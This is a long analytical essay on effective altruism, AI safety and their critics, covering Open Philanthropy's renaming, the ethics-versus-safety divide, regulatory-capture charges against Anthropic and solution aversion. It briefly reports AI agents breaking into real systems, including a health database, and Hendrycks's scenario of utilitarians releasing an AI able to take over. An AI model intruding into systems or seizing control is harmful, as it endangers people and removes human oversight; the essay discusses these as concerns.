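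A new name would fix very few of these complaints. The interviews were loosely structured, so the counts reflect which complaints came to mind, not how many of the 17 interviewees would have agreed with each one. The interviews also took place by 2024, before the administration's attacks, so the same people might now rank the label higher.

Olvera complained in October 2026 that the wrong people have come to represent EA. By Olvera's account, the "doomers", who think AI is more than 50 per cent likely to wipe out humanity, are a loud minority even within AI safety. MacAskill himself found the arguments of their best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disappointing. Most of the AI safety people Olvera knows work on narrow problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and the enforcement of export controls, and many would rather not be called "AI safety".

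Olvera's account of EA is better supported than the account of AI safety. EA's own survey found that about as many members give high priority to global health as to AI risk. The account of AI safety rests on one person's acquaintances, as does Olvera's more serious charge that many doomers privately think disaster is less likely than they claim and express certainty to make people act.

If a loud minority is the problem, dropping the name could make it worse. Executives, government advisers and others with the most to lose have the strongest reason to drop it first. If they do, the people who still use the label become less and less typical of those who share the ideas. Matt Reardon, who wrote the post on "EA adjacency", calls this a free-rider problem because everyone with known ties to EA benefits if respectable people keep the name, but each may do better by dropping it. Some do keep it.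 In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, a series of forum posts, the Google DeepMind safety researcher said he still identified as an effective altruist and not as "EA adjacent".

### What Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours did

On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Its director of communications gave three reasons in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The organisation now worked with many donors, after spending most of its history as the outsourced staff of one foundation, Good Ventures, which belongs to Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. People kept confusing it with better-known organisations. And "open" had partly referred to unusual transparency, such as publishing notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, which became impractical as the staff grew. In the new name, "co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness. The name also refers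 to the way a coefficient multiplies whatever it is paired with.

None of these reasons concerns effective altruism. In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, Gertler (2025) told the EA Forum that some journalists had mistaken the funder for part of OpenAI. Asked whether its relationship with EA would change, he answered "Nope" and said it would keep funding organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

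The official reasons for the name change are specific and plausible, which is some evidence against reading it as an attempt to get away from EA. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through it in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 before the year ended. Reputation may also have played some part, since the branding experiments it funded in 2024 show that its staff had thought about how the public sees EA. But it told the movement's own forum that its ties to EA hadn't changed, which a funder trying to hide those ties would be unlikely to do.

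On the same day, Coefficient also turned its programmes into separate funds that outside donors can join. This change may do more to loosen the association, because donors can now pay for AI safety without also paying for work on farm animals. Critics can still treat the funds as one project, since the same organisation runs them all.

80,000 Hours kept its name when it announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and wanted to act before laws and norms were settled. Its older articles on other causes would stay online, but it would publish few new ones. In the announcement, it answered the question "Are EA values still important?" with "Yes!" In 2026 it still described itself as part of the "EA ecosystem", though it added that its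 audience was much wider than the EA community.

One reader pleaded with 80,000 Hours to launch its AI work under a different name and keep its broad careers service. A staff member replied that the organisation had considered a separate website for AI and might still build one. Reardon objected that the organisation was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Koehler, who works there, answered that people and organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal.

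The reader wanted to protect people in other causes, but a separate name would also have made AI safety somewhat more distinct from EA. Instead, a well-known EA organisation now works almost entirely on AI, which makes it harder for Robinson to persuade anyone that EA and AI safety are different. Neither organisation gave the EA label as a reason for its decision, so neither decision is good evidence that the label does harm.

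### Concealment and long memories

Even if the label does harm, dropping it while keeping the ties may backfire, because it looks like concealment. Reardon noticed that after FTX collapsed, people who had called themselves effective altruists began to say they were "EA adjacent", or to speak as if they barely knew the movement. Anyone who asks about a person's links to EA probably knows about them already, so an evasive answer is unlikely to deceive them and gives them another reason for distrust. Reardon calls this "classic 'the coverup is worse than the crime' territory". He suggests that people say they were involved for several years, sympathise with the core ideas and regard their present work as separate.

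Reardon took his examples from Anthropic, and another forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, explains how such answers can damage trust. Its author trusts the company less to be honest when more is at stake, because it was evasive about something so easy to check. This loss of trust is a serious problem for AI safety, because outsiders can't repeat most of a company's internal tests and have to rely on its word. Researchers and funders run the same risk if they follow the advice that Ahmed and her colleagues saw on the forums, to play down a project's links to EA.

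The objection applies to people who deny their ties to EA, and much less to those who emphasize them less. Reardon doesn't object to people leaving the forum and discussing AI safety without mentioning EA. People can also be sincere in distancing themselves from EA. Some who replied to him described losing trust in the movement's leaders, or suggested that staff at Anthropic disagree with many effective altruists about whether anyone should be building AGI. One compared the problem to a liberal Episcopalian hesitating to say "Christian" to someone who has only met Mormons. Distance may even protect the movement, since Bankman-Fried's fraud did EA enormous damage after he had advertised his ties to it.

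The other objection to renaming is that reporters still link the funder to EA. On the day of the change, Vox published an interview with Coefficient's chief executive, *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), which described EA as the movement the funder is "inescapably associated with". The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the effective altruism community among the causes the funder had supported. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, gives the funder's former name at the top of its entry and calls the funder "left-of-center".

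News reports about a name change naturally mention the old name, so these examples are weak evidence of what the public will remember in five years. But a political opponent needs only one staff member to look up a donor's history. A new name also doesn't help researchers who never had ties to EA but are labeled EA anyway.

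## The view that the dispute is over the movements' ideas and power

Many critics of EA, rationalism and longtermism object to what members believe, which jobs they hold and how much money they control, and renaming an organisation changes none of these. Some critics think the movements worry too much about human extinction, while others suspect that some members would accept extinction, so a funder that answered one complaint could make the other worse.

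### Present harms and human extinction

AI ethics is the study of how AI systems harm people through discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody has to answer for. Much of it began with systems already in use, such as a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. Timnit Gebru, one of its best-known researchers, lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published a month after FTX collapsed, Gebru (2022) argued that EA was driving the agenda of AI research and had set off a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. This accuses EA of adding to present harms as well as neglecting them. If fear of a badly made superintelligence persuades careful people to build one first, that fear speeds up the release of systems that do harm today.

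In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Émile Torres used the acronym TESCREAL to group seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome natural human limits), Extropianism (an optimistic early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of a sudden leap in machine intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Silva's summary in *Whose Safety?* (2026), the paper traces these ideologies back to the eugenics movement through shared ideas about IQ. Adherents hope that superintelligence will bring utopia but fear that it will bring apocalypse, and this fear drives them to build it before anyone else.

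The term TESCREAL helps trace who influenced whom, but it is a poor guide to what a given person wants. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, while Anthropic, which has many ties to EA, is trying to build extremely capable AI. Both fall under TESCREAL, but they would give a minister nearly opposite advice. The term may still reach legislators soon. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, describes plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" that would try to influence newly elected progressives in Congress.

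Silva also tried to measure what safety research leaves out, using language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it a central topic.

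Part of that gap comes from the definitions. The language models had to put each paper into exactly one class. Silva's definition of ethics included discrimination, while the definition of safety covered misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost automatically count as ethics. The growth of safety research also doesn't show that it displaced other research. The conferences accepted 20,160 papers in 2025, almost three times the 6,946 they accepted in 2020, so both fields had room to grow.

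Silva's evidence about companies is harder to dismiss. Most frontier safety frameworks cover the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few require a company to act if its model treats racial groups differently. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions, and under NVIDIA's an ethics committee reviews "unlawful discrimination at scale". The frameworks write safety ideas into company policy, and the dangers they list match the movements' worries much better than Gebru's. Companies may have other reasons for leaving discrimination out, since many countries already had laws against it but no laws about an AI that escapes control.

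People who put extinction first usually reply that nothing could be worse. Silva quotes Tegmark, who said when asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget, which depends on what the next million dollars would achieve in each field. A government can also require tests of hiring software for bias and of language models for dangerous abilities in the same year. Engineers have the more practical complaint that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a system, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument".

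Critics can also accept the long-term worry and still reject the movements. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) agrees that long-term risks and good evidence both matter. But it finds longtermism and EA weak on the social and political effects of AI, and objects to the "outsized resources" they receive.

### How separate the two fields are

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) considers this remark exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

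In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller measured the separation through co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with a single paper, to form a network of 4,564 people.

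Most links (83.1 per cent) joined people in the same field. Another safety researcher was at the other end of 73.5 per cent of links involving a safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. These percentages are consistent with each linked author being counted in only one field. On that assumption, about 47 of every 100 links join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. Safety researchers would then hold about 55 per cent of the link ends and ethics researchers 45 per cent. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about 49 of every 100 links (2 × 0.55 × 0.45) would cross between the fields.

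Indirect links were scarce too. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the field labels.

Their most dramatic claim has much weaker support. According to the abstract, 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, which makes those connections fragile. The detailed results are about authors rather than papers, and show that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure is still 86.4 per cent when the field labels are shuffled. A few prolific people connect the members of almost any co-authorship network, whether or not those members are in dispute.

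Roytburg and Miller also found that 51 per cent of the researchers in the network had published work with keywords from both fields, which is evidence against strong hostility between the two communities. They did not compare safety and ethics with other pairs of specialities, such as computer vision and machine translation, whose researchers may write together just as rarely without any quarrel. Safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from hostility, separate funding or ordinary specialisation.

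### Critics who also fear a catastrophe

Other critics want the world to take extinction more seriously but think effective altruists are the wrong people to prevent it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have become too close to AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead.

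The closeness is easy to document. Karnofsky, who once sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. In the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, another former Open Philanthropy employee plans to stay in a financial position where leaving the company or seeing its shares fall would be comfortable, but admits "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why anyone whose job includes evaluating Anthropic's AI, Claude, would accept shares, since finding Claude unsafe could cost the evaluator a great deal of money.

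Those shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in an offering that valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a "MisAnthropic Statement" about the company's risk-taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. An AI safety organisation was leading a public attack on the AI company with the strongest links to EA, which counts against treating EA and AI safety as a single interest.

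Effective altruists disagree about the companies too. In a forum debate, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, one campaigner gave up on persuading people who take the industry's money. Others objected to being grouped with those people. One had given $30,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, and another pointed out that only 5 per cent of forum users surveyed wanted to accelerate AI. These replies fairly defend most members' opinions, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, because someone who wants AI to slow down can still own shares in an AI company.

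Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, goes further than Williams in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). His target is total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of wellbeing, whichever species enjoys it. AI systems might one day have feelings and get more wellbeing out of a given amount of energy than people can. Suppose humans receive a share *s* of all resources and get *h* units of wellbeing from each unit of resources, while AIs receive the rest and get a larger amount, *a*. Total wellbeing is then

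*sh* + (1 − *s*)*a*

This total grows as *s* shrinks, and is largest when humans get nothing.

Hendrycks notes that the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Under the formula, leaving humans that share lowers the total by at most 0.01 per cent of its maximum. Even a utilitarian with a slight attachment to humanity, or a slight doubt about the theory, would have reason to accept so small a loss. Hendrycks answers that nobody can control the future so precisely. He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge, and that utilitarians who think this a terrible waste then release an AI that can take over. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he still calls utilitarian influence in the AI industry an "insider threat" and suggests that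 the US government block it once AI can do most AI research by itself.

Hendrycks has little evidence of how common such views are. He cites the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates for the whole profession, and Hendrycks gives no figure for effective altruists or safety teams.

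EA also isn't the same as utilitarianism, as MacAskill and Pummer insist, and its members spend heavily on preventing extinction. Even someone who wanted happy machines to inherit the Earth would have to solve alignment first, because an AI that escaped control might pursue goals that made nobody happy. Such a person and a humanist could support the same research for years, though Hendrycks is right that they might then disagree completely about who should be in charge. His own alternative, Eigenism, weights care for others by how closely they are connected to oneself. It avoids replacing humanity, but it needs a further limit, or it could also excuse favouring one's own nation or race.

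### Who controls the money

Critics on the left base their case on the movement's grants. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at about $840 million, of which nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to long-term and existential risk and about $150 million (18 per cent) to global health and development. The article accepts that bednets are a good use of money, but argues that EA's founding principles now rank far below supporting a small, privileged subculture around the technology industry, with its own conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Robinson may be right that global health received more than AI for many years, but that no longer describes what the movement's largest funder does.

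The Jacobin article also argues that AI safety fails EA's own criteria for choosing problems. It says that AI safety isn't tractable, because nobody has a robust technical plan for it, and can't be neglected when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. The argument about neglect fails because investors in a company that sells AI are not paying for safety research. The argument about tractability is stronger, although the lack of a plan may also be a reason to look for one.

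*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic, claims that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. This may be true of some donors, but the elite can hardly all share a belief in EA when Sacks, a wealthy technology investor, is among its loudest opponents. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) makes a more general criticism that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. She argues that even honest philanthropy can go wrong, and that EA relies on the assumptions of standard economics, which treat the economy as if it raised no ethical questions.

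Anthropic's IPO made these complaints more urgent. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization" and expects the IPO to bring the movement billions of dollars. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that many of the company's newly rich employees are effective altruists, openly or secretly, or are at least curious about EA. Neither writer says how many. If the donations come, some will probably go to organisations that evaluate AI companies. Those organisations would then depend on donors who lose money when Anthropic gets a bad report.

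Critics can make these objections without denying that AI is dangerous. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* accepts that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe and asks why private companies should have so much power over the outcome.

The movement's most prominent defender is the philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay about a drowning child helped to inspire its founders. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) cites GiveWell's estimate that donations saved 340,000 lives, and puts those donations at $1.4 billion, or about $4,100 per life. He adds that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and that AI agents have since broken into real computer systems, including an Australian government health database.

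Singer was answering the Trump administration, so his reply only partly addresses the critics on the left. The lives saved show that EA doesn't fund only itself. But Jacobin already approves of bednets, and past successes don't settle how the movement should divide its money today or who should decide. His point about AI agents is a better answer to Gebru's side of the argument, because an AI that breaks into a health database harms people now, in just the way safety researchers had feared.

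Some effective altruists want to compromise with the critics. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes that the movement work on neglected problems beyond traditional AI safety, such as the concentration of power among a few people. This would answer part of the complaint about power, but the paper's list of problems also includes the welfare of AI systems, which would confirm Hendrycks's suspicions.

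### When an idea's origin counts against it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is true or false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence for the structure, but later experiments confirmed it.

The argument from eugenics risks the mistake of judging ideas by their origins. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, were eugenicists, yet researchers who study racial bias now use it without hesitation. The origins of AI safety would matter if its arguments still relied on eugenic assumptions, for example if a forecast of superintelligence assumed that intelligence is inborn and can be ranked on a single scale. A critic would have to identify such an assumption and show that the forecast fails without it.

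Support from people outside a movement can also show that an idea no longer depends on it. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received EA funding, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Still, it is hard to believe that so many of them were expressing loyalty to EA.

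Who drew up a list of AI dangers is fair evidence of what it leaves out. Suppose ten dangers from AI are equally serious, and a movement investigates four and proves them real. Its claims are all true, but a government that adopts its list deals with only 40 per cent of the danger. The government has no reason to drop any of the four because of who drew up the list, but it has a good reason to ask other people what is missing. This is the strongest part of Gebru's case. A community as white and male as EA will probably notice some harms later than others, and the frontier safety frameworks have the gaps one would then expect.

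It is also fair to ask who gains from proposed rules, since a company that proposes costly ones may be hoping to shut out smaller rivals, which critics call regulatory capture. The rules may still be good, but an official has reason to seek a second opinion from someone who wouldn't profit from them.

### A worked example: testing for help with bioweapons

To find out whether a safety idea needs a movement's philosophy, one can write down its premises and cross out those that only members accept. The case for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has four:

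1. A dangerous pathogen could kill many people who are alive today.
2. Some people would use one if they had the skill.
3. An AI model might supply part of that skill.
4. Its developer can find this out before release and add safeguards.

None of these mentions future generations, utilitarianism or the welfare of machines, so nothing needs crossing out.

The test can be an ordinary experiment. For example, a developer could give 200 volunteers with no training in biology harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the model. If 12 of the first hundred and 30 of the second succeeded, the success rate would be 18 percentage points higher with the model. That is about three times the standard error of 5.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A person can check this result without knowing who first thought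 of the test.

The benefit doesn't depend on longtermism either. If the resulting safeguards lowered the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 1 in 10,000, they would save 100 lives a year in expectation (1,000,000 × 0.0001). The US government typically values a life at $9.5 million, so the benefit would be worth $950 million a year, far more than such an experiment would cost.

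The designers' background can still affect what they choose to test. Sumnima Singh, also writing in AI Frontiers, argues that most studies of this risk look at how AI helps novices, although experts with AI assistance could be far more dangerous. Her argument is a reason to add experts to the test. The four premises also don't imply that a company should test for bioweapons instead of discrimination, so someone who shares Gebru's priorities can support this test and demand one for discrimination too.

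Some of the movements' arguments fail without longtermism. In MacAskill and Pummer's calculation, cutting the probability of extinction by 10^-13 was worth 1,000 lives only because the calculation counted future people. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same cut saves an expected 0.0008 lives (8 × 10^9 × 10^-13). An official who rejects longtermism can dismiss that argument and still require the bioweapons test.

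## The view that interests explain the resistance

Even the bioweapons test costs a developer money, and a bad result could delay a release. Some people think such expenses and delays explain most of the resistance to safety ideas, whatever either side says about philosophy. They disagree about whose interests matter. Some point to investors and officials who would lose from safety rules and who attack EA because it is an easy target. Others point to the safety advocates themselves, who may gain donations, influence or a lead over their rivals when people are afraid of AI.

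An interest need not be financial. Officials' fear of losing ground to China counts too, even if they own no shares in AI companies.

### A convenient target

Forlini reports that Trump and other opponents of regulation use culture-war rhetoric against EA to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before legislators act on it. Some effective altruists have called for open borders, and some regard gender as a social construct. Critics on social media have exploited both views to attack EA.

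David Sacks, the best-known of these opponents, was Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* mocks him for worrying about every case of regulatory capture except his own. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, published the interview *David Sacks* (2025), which offers to expose the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies.

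But investors stand on both sides. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys" in October 2025, said his own firm had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). People's investments help predict which company they will defend, but are a poor guide to whether they are right.

Sacks's stated reasons support this view better than his investments do. In August 2026 he objected to what he called "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. He wrote that such an agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. These objections concern only the harm the rule would do, and they would apply equally if people who had never heard of EA had proposed it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV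 for AI'*, thinks Sacks exaggerates this harm. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and some of China's AI laws, such as those on identifying AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, and held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* links the dispute to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had backed. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers.

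Clark called the attack "perplexing". A week later, Anthropic's chief executive responded more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers. He said the company would have preferred a single federal standard, but Congress was moving too slowly. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier company that refused to sell its services to firms under Chinese control, which cost it revenue.

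The exemption matters because part of the cost of obeying a law is the same for every company. Suppose a law costs each developer $5 million a year. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would lose 10 per cent of it, while Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, would lose about 0.07 per cent. SB 53 exempts the start-up, so it would pay nothing. A rival with revenue of $600 million would still pay 0.8 per cent, about twelve times Anthropic's share. The law might therefore give Anthropic a slight advantage over mid-sized competitors, but it could hardly do much damage to start-ups.

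Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". If the bill mainly protected big companies, the others should have wanted it too. Anthropic may have expected to comply more cheaply than its rivals because it already did much of what the law required, but that is a much narrower charge than the one Sacks made.

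Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, interpreted the quarrel as a real difference of belief about the technology. Sacks saw gradual improvement and a competitive market, while Clark saw systems that their makers don't fully understand and that may learn to improve themselves. Albergotti's judgement that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" is based on years of listening to companies, which is weak evidence, but Sacks later moved towards the same position. According to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, he conceded on a podcast on 27 March 2026 that Anthropic's motive might be ideological. He said the result was still a form of capture, because a system in which companies need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips would protect big companies from newcomers.

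The revised charge is easier to defend. Economists speak of "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. One company can have both motives. If Sacks is right about the effect, Anthropic's sincerity is no defence, and the dispute depends on the details of each rule. Amodei said in an August 2026 post, quoted by Kahn, that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. SB 53 fits that description, but a licensing system would fit it only with a similar exemption for smaller companies.

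Some people who are much more worried about AI than Sacks is also think Anthropic profits from its reputation for safety. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that its staff are genuinely concerned. But he complains that Anthropic "makes it okay for anybody to build AI" by building it while presenting safety as a problem the company can solve.

Some on the left also make a version of this argument. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to respond to bad findings by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies avoid regulation by flooding the debate with possible future dangers, whereas Sacks thinks the same talk leads to regulation. Both could be partly right if talk of extinction leads to rules about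 future models and distracts legislators from present harms. But anyone who says that fear serves the industry has to specify which rules it produces or prevents.

### The map of donors

In November 2025 Sacks extended the charge from one company to a network. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI, and cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations that warn about existential risk, including university laboratories, non-profits and blogs. She traces much of their money to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune's Eva Roytburg (2025) reports that these donors had together given more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy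 by far the largest source.

The map is useful for counting independent voices. If ten groups with the same main donor sign a letter, a minister should give it less weight than a letter from ten unconnected groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so some people who fund warnings about AI have had a financial stake in a company that advertises its caution.

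However, having the same donor doesn't prove that groups are following a common plan. Weiss-Blatt calls the network "top down", but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Eva Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

Little evidence supports Sacks's further claim that the money created the public's distrust. He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy. A fairer test would be whether people trust AI more in other rich democracies where these donors spend little. Adelstein also made the good objection that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the donors pay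 groups to warn about. That has become less true. In a Politico poll from September 2026, cited by Forlini, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, so the public had reasons for alarm that did not come from donors.

Weiss-Blatt also criticises people without EA money. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, her review of a 2026 documentary, she discounts the campaigner Tristan Harris partly because his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute. But she also attacks the journalist Karen Hao, whom she places among the voices on AI ethics, without relying on a funding link. She objects to Hao's alarming claims about data centres' water use, a subject on which Hao's book had contained a figure that was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

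### Disliking the remedy and doubting the problem

Sacks rejects a licensing system for AI and thinks people exaggerate the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This suggests he sees no need for a licence because he sees little danger. But people can also reason in the opposite direction, as Campbell and Kay (2014) found in *Solution Aversion*. People are more likely to doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy.

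Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. They then assessed a policy for dealing with the rise. Some were given a policy that emphasised a carbon tax or other government regulation, and others one that emphasised the free market, for instance through innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22 per cent of those given the regulatory policy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55 per cent of those given the free-market policy. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

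Liberals behaved similarly when the proposed answer to violent break-ins was looser gun laws. Supporters of gun control were then more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If 60 of the participants in the climate experiment were Republicans, split equally between the two remedies, the gap of 33 percentage points would have a standard error of about 12 points, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) later surveyed over 1,000 people and found that belief in climate change was associated with support for climate policy among Democrats, independents and Republicans. But they acknowledged that they could not tell from their data whether doubt about climate change led people to oppose the policy or opposition to the policy led them to doubt climate change.

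Surveys about AI have the same limitation. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), respondents who found the current rules too lax had a 59.8 per cent chance of being strongly concerned that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7 per cent among those who found the rules appropriate. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who see AI as more of a risk than an opportunity more strongly prefer regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation. Fear may lead people to want rules, but dislike of rules may also lead people to play down the fear, and a survey that asks about both at once can't separate these effects.

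If solution aversion affects beliefs about AI as it did beliefs about the climate, the interests view can also explain resistance from voters who have no money at stake. Renaming the movement would then achieve little, because the climate experiment changed people's beliefs without naming any movement. Safety advocates would do better to offer conservatives a remedy they can accept, such as making companies liable for the harm their products cause.

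### How to tell interests from a harmful label

If interests explain the resistance, costlier rules should meet more of it, and safety advocates with no ties to EA should meet as much as effective altruists do for the same rule. If the EA label causes the resistance, even a cheap rule should meet more of it once people connect the rule with EA.

An experiment could test this by varying the rule and the sponsor separately. *Controversy matters* describes an experiment that varied the rule. Participants read an article by an invented scientist, Dr Wilson, who gave information about a danger and in some versions also called for a law, either to warn the public or to mandate a solution. An AI version would also have to vary Dr Wilson's employer. The invented figures below show the percentage of officials who would support each proposal under three explanations.

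| Proposal | Only cost matters | Only the label matters | Opponents use the label against costly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap rule, sponsor without EA ties | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Cheap rule, EA-linked sponsor | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Costly rule, sponsor without EA ties | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Costly rule, EA-linked sponsor | 40 | 50 | 20 |

The last column describes what people usually mean when they call EA a convenient target. Opponents ignore the movement until a rule threatens them, and then use it to win over officials who would otherwise have supported the rule. Interests explain when the attack starts, but it succeeds only because the EA label, and not just the rule's cost, turns officials against the rule.

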